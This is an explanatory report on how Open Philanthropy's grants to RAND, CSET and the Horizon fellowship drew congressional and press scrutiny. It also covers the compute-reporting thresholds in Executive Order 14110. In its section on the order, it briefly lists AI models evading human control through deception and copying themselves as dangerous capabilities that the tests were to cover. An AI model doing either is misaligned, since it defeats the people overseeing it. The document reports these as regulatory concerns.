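# Congressional and Press Scrutiny of Open Philanthropy's Influence on US Compute and AI Security Policy

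## Open Philanthropy, RAND and the ways outside experts reach government

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 and 2024 reporters and members of Congress asked whether it had gained undue influence over United States policy on artificial intelligence. They pointed out that it funded the salaries of congressional fellows and supported think tanks, one of which, the RAND Corporation, reportedly helped the White House draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The foundation and its grantees denied that the money influenced anyone's advice.

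### The foundation

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna set up to give away their wealth. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but stayed closely tied to the couple. For most of its history, its employees worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). They studied causes and recommended grants, which the couple funded. Many grants therefore appear in the public records of both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

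Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to advise more donors. It reported that it had given over $4 billion in total with Moskovitz and Tuna, and had directed just over $100 million for other donors in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors have mostly backed global health, so the money for the AI grants at issue in Washington very likely came almost entirely from Moskovitz and Tuna.

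Critics of Open Philanthropy often described it through its link to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many effective altruists give to cheap, proven health programmes in poor countries. Part of the movement instead gives priority to the risk that advanced AI or engineered pathogens could cause mass casualties or human extinction, reasoning that such a disaster would be so large that even a small cut in its probability is very valuable. The foundation chooses causes in a similar way, by how many people a problem affects, how little money it already attracts and how much additional money would help. It also funds the movement directly, and recommended a grant of about $23 million to support the Centre for Effective Altruism. But it has funded malaria vaccine trials, housing reform and farm animal welfare too.

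The weak point in the calculation is the probability, which nobody can measure for an event that has never happened. For goals that are hard to observe, such as lowering the risk of bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving says it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" and relies more on its staff's judgement.

### Paying for advice on AI

Open Philanthropy dates its funding of AI safety to 2015. It made its fullest early case for funding policy advice with a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that AI might change the world, that demands for government action would become more frequent as it advanced, and that the results would depend on how well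 officials understood it. The foundation thought national security officials tended to treat technological superiority as if it were safety, though a lead over rivals does nothing to prevent accidents or an arms race. It thought a think tank with good standing among those officials could correct this.

The foundation also listed its doubts, writing that heavy regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time" and that CSET might bring it about simply by drawing attention to the subject. Four years later, critics accused the foundation's grantees of pushing for licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to build advanced AI.

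Sources differ on how much CSET received after that. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which opened the controversy on 13 October 2023, reported $42 million for 2021 and a total of $97 million. The foundation's own records show more. Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* adds $38.92 million over three years. That makes $46.92 million for the year and nearly $102 million in all, which fits CSET's own announcement of more than $100 million in total funding. The higher total is better supported, but Politico's broader point that CSET's money came almost entirely from one funder holds with either figure.

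### Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott

Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, connects most of the institutions in the later disputes. He had worked for years in global health and had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy judged that he shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible". It based much of its case for the 2019 grant on him and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

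Matheny left CSET in March 2021 for the Biden White House, where he held senior posts on technology and national security until June 2022. The foundation made its $38.92 million grant to CSET five months after he left, so it evidently had come to trust the institution as well as him. Matheny then became chief executive of RAND, and the foundation began funding it too.

RAND is much older and larger. It began in the years after the Second World War with the Air Force as its patron, and by 2023 it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's interview *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. Its staff study defence, health and education, mostly for government clients.

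Jeff Alstott, an information scientist whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, was among them. He had worked with Matheny in the White House. In September 2023, he testified to a Senate subcommittee about the threat AI could pose to human survival, especially through biological weapons. Matheny made a similar case to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and recommended licensing.

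### What RAND received

The foundation's grants to RAND are listed on several pages. The two that matter most for the later disputes are in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, for April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, for October 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* list smaller ones.

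| Award date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund for policymakers | Good Ventures |
| May 2023, by Politico's account | $14 million ($10 million in Politico) | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; RAND's graduate school; China research centre; research fund | Open Philanthropy |
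| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

Politico wrote in October 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, which appears to combine the April gift of $5.5 million with a $10 million biosecurity gift. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later cited $16 million, which is exactly the sum of the April gift and the $10.5 million October gift. The totals are similar, but only the April gift is included in both.

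The three 2023 gifts add up to $26 million if the biosecurity gift was $10 million, as Politico reported. A May 2024 version of the foundation's page lists $14 million, which would raise the sum to $30 million. The foundation most likely enlarged the gift after Politico's report, though the two figures could also belong to separate gifts. Either way, both published totals understate what RAND received from the foundation in 2023.

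Politico also described the April gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI". That phrase is the name of the foundation's programme for AI grants. The gift's stated uses were broader, covering technology policy training and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

All seven payments in the table were discretionary gifts, or appear to have been. A discretionary gift lets the recipient's chief executive choose projects within an agreed field, whereas an ordinary research grant pays for a project that the funder has read about and approved. Open Philanthropy explained its choice of Matheny by saying it was "impressed with Matheny's past work" at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

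Such terms give a funder a good answer to the claim that it bought a particular report, since it did not choose the projects. But it may not need to choose them if it has chosen a chief executive who already shares its view of what is important. The terms also make the money hard to trace, because a reader of the grant page cannot tell which RAND study or salary the grant paid for.

Open Philanthropy's grants were small relative to RAND's revenue. Cruz's figure of $16 million equals less than 5 per cent of one year's income, and even $30 million is under 9 per cent, whereas CSET depended almost entirely on one donor. But most of RAND's income pays for work on questions set by clients. Matheny told ChinaTalk that sponsors "own the question" while RAND owns the results, and that much of RAND's unconstrained funding came from foundations. Such funding lets researchers decide what to study, so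 a few million dollars of it can affect the agenda more than the same amount of contract work. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis.

In October 2025 RAND merged the Technology and Security Policy Center, which had received the $6 million, with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

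### Fellowships, borrowed staff and drafts

Congress and the federal agencies employ few people who know AI well, so outsiders supply that expertise in three main ways, all of them legal.

In a fellowship, an outside organisation selects a specialist and pays the salary, and a government office or think tank hosts the person for about a year. The office supervises the work but spends little or nothing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress both fund congressional fellows this way. So does the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022". Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

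An IPA assignment, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, lets a federal agency borrow an employee of a university, a nonprofit, or a state or local government for a post that is hard to fill. The employee stays on the home institution's payroll and normally returns there afterwards. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency may extend it for two more. The agency and the institution agree on whether the agency reimburses all, part or none of the salary. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the employee during the assignment.

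Whether the government reimburses an expert's employer matters a good deal to the charges against the foundation. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced one case through records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, by then in the White House, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

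Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's White House work, and the foundation did not. He was still loosely connected to the foundation, because it provided almost all the funding for the centre he came from, whose founder had hired him. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them, which is different from dictating their opinions. The case would look worse if the government had reimbursed nothing, because a centre dependent on one donor would then have been paying a White House official.

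Outside experts need no statutory authority to send officials advice or drafts. An official may ask an expert for a memo, a figure or a paragraph of draft regulation, or the expert may send one unasked. In April 2023 Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. Such exchanges leave few records because nobody changes employer and usually no money is paid. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act can uncover an agency's emails, as they did Buchanan's paperwork, but the Act does not apply to Congress.

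### Compute

Much of the advice in dispute concerned compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers measure it in operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each performed a thousand trillion operations per second would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days if they never idled.

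Governments took up this measure for practical reasons. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a very large training run is a rough sign that a system will be powerful. A company can estimate a run's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also depends on specialised chips, which a handful of firms make and large users gather in data centres, so a government can track them or block their export. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Buchanan helped to shape.

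A compute threshold applies the same measure to domestic developers, requiring a company to report to the government if it uses more than a set number of operations. Anyone who advises on that number is therefore also advising on which companies the rule will cover. The number is a crude proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, a model can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold that once covered every powerful model no longer covers some of them. A threshold set too low burdens companies whose systems threaten nobody.

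### Chronology

- **13 October 2023:** Politico reports on the foundation-funded fellows in Congress. Fortune (2023) takes up the story four days later.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters.
- **November 2023:** The administration sets up the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests for AI systems.
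- **December 2023:** Politico reports on RAND's part in drafting the order, and members of the House Science Committee write to NIST about the institute's plans to fund outside research.
- **2024:** Senator Cruz writes to federal agencies about their use of IPA assignments to recruit AI staff.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the order.

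## The October 2023 report on foundation-funded fellows in Congress

Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 report for Politico centred on the fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into AI regulation with three other senators: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, as Lazzaro (2023) recounted in her Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

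Another fellow worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee who had recently announced plans for AI licensing. That fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which were both involved in AI rules, and at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Much of this was already public. An Open Philanthropy grant page lists all 15 members of the first group, from 2022, and their hosts. Two were in Congress, one with Heinrich and one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee on space and science. Three were in the executive branch, at the Pentagon's policy office, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security. The other ten went to think tanks, including CSET. Nobody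 on the list worked for Rounds, Young or Blumenthal, so their fellows probably belonged to the second group, which started in 2023.

Lazzaro's claim that the foundation "covertly" wielded influence is therefore too strong. The foundation had advertised the programme openly, and by August 2022 it was publishing the fellows' backgrounds online. Anyone could have looked up who paid Heinrich's fellow, though a reader of the senator's bills would have had little reason to do so.

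It is harder to establish what the fellows did once they arrived. Open Philanthropy told applicants in its *Technology Policy Fellowship* that congressional fellows would research policy, educate members and colleagues, prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation. The critics therefore had evidence that the job could affect laws, but neither Lazzaro's account nor the foundation's records connect any fellow to a particular clause.

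The foundation offered congressional fellows $105,000 a year, plus $15,000 towards health care, for an initial 12 months that could be extended to 24. Fellows trained full time in Washington for three weeks, then spent three weeks interviewing with congressional offices. The foundation made introductions, but fellows had to find an office that would take them or leave the programme. Because offices could turn down fellows they disliked, the foundation's main power was in deciding who entered the pool.

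### How the foundation chose fellows

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the foundation and Horizon were separate, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile account in the conservative magazine The New American. He said that Horizon's founders had at first run the programme as consultants, before they had their own organisation that could pay the fellows, and he denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

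Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, gave a similar account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), nearly seven weeks after the Politico report. He had got to know Open Philanthropy while working at CSET. He had never run a nonprofit, so the foundation agreed to incubate the fellowship while he ran it. He said the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning.

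The recruitment notices complicate both answers. When Open Philanthropy launched the programme in 2021, it posted a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, listing what it would look for besides seniority. The first criterion was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", longtermism being the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The second and third were aptitude for policy work and some relevant expertise. In a question session that summer, Open Philanthropy said the application form asked candidates how their interests and plans fitted the foundation's goals on technology.

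Open Philanthropy (2022) invited applications for the second group in August 2022. It kept the sentence about alignment with its priorities but dropped the word "longtermist", and now referred to its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". Fellows working in October 2023 had almost certainly applied under one of these two notices, because the second group did not start work until 2023.

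Zwetsloot's account can still be true, since he may have picked the fellows without the foundation's supervision. But the programme carried the foundation's name and had published the foundation's criteria. The foundation's answer in the 2021 session suggests that this was deliberate. When asked what limited the programme's growth, it said it needed staff who knew both Washington and the foundation's priorities. Levine's statement that the two organisations were separate describes Horizon after it became independent much better than it describes the fellowship's first two rounds.

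How much this matters depends on what "alignment" meant in practice. A person can think AI's long-term effects are important and still oppose licensing, and the foundation's description of suitable candidates included anyone with relevant expertise and an interest in a policy career. The 2021 form asked each candidate to defend one policy the government should adopt, which is a reasonable test of whether someone can do the job but also let the selectors see an applicant's politics. The notices show that the foundation favoured people who shared its sense of which problems were important, but not that it required a position on any bill.

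Horizon has changed the wording it uses to recruit fellows. Its notice in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invites people who want to work on "the hardest problems in emerging technology policy" and describes strong candidates as having shown expertise in their chosen technology. Where it advertises has changed less. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* promotes the fellowship on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, files it under "Global catastrophic risks", the site's own label. Advertising in these places will attract many applicants who share the foundation's concerns, even if nobody screens for them. A public university's careers office also circulates the notice, so the pool is probably broader than it was in 2021.

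### When a funder's interest is a conflict

Tim Stretton directs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. He argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws that govern it, and called this "a conflict of interest". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated his remarks in November 2025.

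Stretton considered the arrangement improper, though it was legal. Lazzaro attributed its legality to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which a nonprofit's employee can work in a federal agency, but senators' offices take fellows under the Senate's own rules. Rule 41 bars an office from using someone full time for more than 90 days unless the person is a government employee or agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. A fellow whom Horizon pays must therefore follow the same code as an aide on the Senate's payroll.

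Stretton's principle is broader than his example. In his example, an industry pays for the people who regulate it, and a company clearly gains or loses money from the rules. Open Philanthropy is a foundation, and whether its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic gave it a financial stake is a separate dispute. But under his principle, a funder can have an interest in a policy simply because it wants the policy to pass. Open Philanthropy had that kind of interest. It wrote on the fellowship page that managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology was among its top priorities and that government policy would shape those effects.

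After a fellow has arrived, a funder can act on such an interest by giving instructions, though nothing in the record suggests that Open Philanthropy did. It can also control opportunities the fellow may want next. Under the foundation's 2022 terms, a fellow could stay for a second term only if the foundation, the fellow and the host all agreed. The foundation also funded several of the think tanks where a fellow might look for a job afterwards. A fellow could easily notice both facts without anyone mentioning them.

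Zwetsloot defended Horizon by saying that it takes no policy positions and that the fellow and the host office decide what the fellow works on. He gave examples of work that had little to do with AI catastrophe, including auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. One fellow helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme. Horizon's written policy is to work independently of its donors and refuse money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes.

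That policy would stop a company that wanted a clause deleted from a bill, but it would do little about a donor who wants more people in government who take AI catastrophe seriously, because such a donor has no specific outcome to declare and may sincerely believe that better staffing will lead to good policy.

The Chronicle also asked Zwetsloot about fellows who, like Blumenthal's, came from large AI companies. He replied that former employees don't necessarily support the companies they left and that some are quite critical of them. Zwetsloot himself had worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months.

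Zwetsloot also argued that the fellowships met a need. While recruiting for CSET, he had met people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and employers found it safer to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. Horizon pays enough to bring technical people in but deliberately stays near government salaries, so that it attracts people who would accept government jobs later. Zwetsloot conceded that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that the government needed its own permanent experts. The need for expertise is the strongest part of his case, because an office that turned the fellows away would often have had nobody else to ask. It is also a reason for Congress to pay for the expertise itself, which would remove Stretton's objection.

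### Other fellowships and the December report

Stretton's principle would apply well beyond Horizon. The American Political Science Association has brought political scientists, journalists and other professionals onto congressional staffs since 1953 (APSA 2023). Johnson (2023), writing for the American Physical Society, describes a physics fellow who helped write and introduce bills in a Tennessee congressman's office; physicists have an interest in how Congress funds physics. A fellowship named after the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy, places people in Congress and the executive branch to work on health policy. Open Philanthropy cited that programme as a model for its own.

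According to Health Policy Fellows, the health fellowship's conflict-of-interest rules require participants to step back from board seats and fiduciary duties by November, before they interview for assignments, and to stop work on research grants once their orientation ends. These rules address the fellows' other commitments but not the funder's interest in health policy.

TechCongress, a fellowship for technologists, is the closest comparison to Horizon. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) reported that it would reach its goal of placing 24 technologists in Congress that year. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed 15 fellows in members' offices by November 2025, more than three years after its first group started. One TechCongress fellow in 2023 worked on AI research and standards for the majority staff of a House Science subcommittee, so that committee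 had fellows from both programmes. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2025) lists a fellow working on AI and competition policy with Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. Politico's headline about a network that "took over Washington" looks exaggerated beside these numbers. Horizon's placements were still unusual, because all three of Schumer's partners on AI had a Horizon fellow.

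On 3 December 2023 Bordelon published a second report, *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft*. It concerned the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had long placed scientists in government. As The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* summarised it, technology companies were backing the association and so indirectly paying for researchers who worked on AI regulation in Congress. Critics feared that the companies would shape the rules in their own favour.

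Stretton's phrase about an industry inserting its staffers fits this case better than Horizon's. Microsoft and Google sell AI, and a strict law would cost them money. The scientific association, with its age and reputation, was an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon was between Open Philanthropy and its fellows. Anyone who thinks an intermediary is enough protection in one case has to explain why it isn't in the other. Bordelon applied the same scrutiny to both, which counts against the complaint that he had singled out effective altruists.

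The objection specific to Horizon is about how fellows were selected. During the 2021 session someone asked Open Philanthropy how its programme would differ from TechCongress and the science association's fellowship. The foundation expected the experience to be very similar, with much the same target offices in Congress and the executive branch, but said it was "particularly excited to support fellows" who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. An ordinary science fellowship chooses people for their knowledge, whatever their opinions. Open Philanthropy also wanted fellows who shared its view of what mattered, and at first it paid for the whole programme. A rule against selecting for the funder's priorities would have affected this programme and left much of the rest alone, whereas a ban on fellows whose funders have interests would end most fellowships.

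Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum were divided. Some accused Politico of a record of unfair coverage and thought it had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. They were especially annoyed that the article portrayed concern about long-term risk as careless, when effective altruists had written at length about how likely such risks were. Others thought the questions about conflicts of interest were fair. One guessed, with about 70 per cent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with the usual ways companies and foundations court congressional staff, and invited correction from anyone with evidence. Another told other members to stop complaining about journalists, because the foundation did have influence in Congress, and to explain their case better to people outside the movement.

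### What the Washington Examiner added in 2025

The argument in October 2023 was about what fellows might do, but two years later the Examiner could point to work they had done, some of it on compute. Horizon had published a profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose work included "supporting export controls". A second profile described a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers controls on chips, who studied how export controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to continue working in government.

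These profiles are the best evidence that Horizon fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists favour, because Horizon published them itself. They don't show that the fellows changed the policy. The chip controls dated from October 2022, and the Examiner acknowledged that many national security officials with no link to effective altruism supported them.

The newspaper also examined Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, his office had also worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no reply. That leaves only an overlap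 in timing and subject. Hosts decide what their fellows do, so it is just as likely that Banks wanted someone with technical knowledge because he already cared about chips.

The Examiner counted 15 fellows in members' offices, of whom nine had worked for Republicans and six for Democrats. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. These placements make it hard to describe the programme as partisan, but they are less relevant to the 2023 charge that the foundation's view of AI risk was reaching both parties.

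Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. A person close to the institute added that some fellows doubted both export controls and effective altruism, and that some had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against heavy regulation. The essays are stronger evidence than Horizon's statement because anyone can read them. They suggest that the selection criteria of 2021 and 2022 either allowed for disagreement or have since lapsed. Horizon's statement is hard to accept for the early groups, unless it does not consider shared priorities a form of ideology.

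The Examiner added more to the story about Horizon's funding than about its influence. It reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million that the Chronicle had reported Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot had told the Chronicle that Horizon needed to raise money from a wide range of sources, and its other supporters then included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. By the end of 2023, Horizon was a separate organisation but still far from financially independent.

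Later donors are harder to identify. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, from the tax-filing database Grantable, shows about $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends where it should go. The Examiner found millions more from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which works the same way. Because the filings list only the sponsor, the money may have come from dozens of people or from the same couple as before. This gap in disclosure is larger than it was in 2022, when Open Philanthropy published the grant and the fellows' names on one page.

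Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a group that advises entrepreneurs on giving, found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. The Examiner treated the same tendency as a way for Horizon's influence to outlast the fellowship. Open Philanthropy had hoped for it from the start, saying in 2021 that much of the programme's value lay in moving people into careers that included time in the US government. Once an office hires a former fellow, though, taxpayers pay the salary and the funder loses any say over renewal. This largely removes the conflict that Stretton described, although the foundation still played a part in deciding who got the first job.

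## What Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seventeen days after Politico's report on the fellows. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2023) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, on subjects including privacy, consumer protection and support for workers. Most of these were tasks for the agencies themselves, but Section 4.2, which contained the compute reporting provisions, put duties on private companies. That section is also the part of the order that matters most to the dispute over RAND's role in drafting it.

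Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying them. Companies could drop the voluntary commitments, but the order instructed the Commerce Department to demand the information.

### Which models counted

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, without labels written by people. The models must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, they must perform well at tasks that pose a serious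 risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

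The last condition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how well a model will perform at these tasks until it exists. The order therefore covered companies developing "potential" dual-use models and used compute to identify them. Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary set them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

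The lower number presumably reflected a worry that a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. But the definition, read strictly, would have excluded many of the models that the biological threshold was meant to catch, because it required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained only on protein sequences does not meet the first requirement and may fall far short of the second.

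### What companies had to report

A company developing a covered model, or showing an intention to develop one, had to give the government information on an ongoing basis about three things:

- its current and planned training activities, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, which are the parameters that training produces, and how the company protected them;
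- how the model performed in red-team testing, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The weights matter because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Biden told NIST to write guidance for the tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself. That section of the order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had run none would have had no results to report.

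The second duty required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included owners who never trained a model, such as a firm that rented out its machines.

A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Transitively means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C count as connected. The networking condition excluded large collections of computers that could not exchange data quickly enough to train one model together efficiently.

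### The thresholds in practice

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below that speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 35 per cent utilisation, the same run would take about 33 days.

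Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, publishes estimates of the compute used to train well-known models. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Both figures are uncertain because the companies did not publish the totals, but a moderate error would not move either one across the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

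| Training run | Operations | Time at full speed | Time at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | 10²³ | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 days | 6.6 days |
| General model threshold | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days | 33 days |
| Grok-3 (Epoch AI estimate) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 53 days | 152 days |

The times are for a single cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 chips if each performed a thousand trillion operations per second.

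GPT-4, the most famous model of its day, used about a fifth of the compute that would have triggered a report, so the order exempted it and applied to the next generation of models.

A company could also reach one threshold without reaching the other. A cluster of 10,000 of those chips would have a tenth of the computing power that required reporting, but running nonstop at full speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. The company would then have to report the model but not the cluster. Biological models could reach their threshold on much smaller systems, because a cluster with a hundredth of the reportable computing power would need little more than a day at full speed.

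### Cloud providers with foreign customers

In Section 4.2, Biden also directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations for US cloud providers. A provider would have to report the training run and the customer's identity when a foreign person used its service to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, and a companion provision required them to verify their customers' names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses.

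Under this duty, a cloud company would report on its customer, whereas developers reported on themselves. The duty was also narrower. A domestic company had to report if either its model or its cluster exceeded the relevant threshold, but the cloud provision applied only if the model needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it on a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer could have avoided being reported by renting a slower cluster for longer.

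Biden also relied on a different legal authority for this provision, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. He tied the provision to a 2015 emergency declaration over cyberattacks. By the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for cloud companies, Mobile World Live reported.

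### Reporting and licensing

None of these provisions required a company to get the government's permission, and the order did not adopt the licensing that Matheny and Alstott had called for. Section 4.2 required companies to give the Commerce Department information, but it set no safety standard for models. A company could continue training and release its model whatever the information showed.

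Critics who saw reporting as a first step towards licensing could point to section 4.4 of the order. It directed the Homeland Security Secretary to study AI models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models". The administration was clearly considering more than disclosure, though the order gave nobody the power to act on the recommendations by requiring licences.

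### The Defense Production Act

Biden imposed the duties on developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct American industry for national defence. Presidents have used the law routinely. Roll Call noted that Trump used it against COVID-19 to limit exports of medical goods and increase production of essential supplies.

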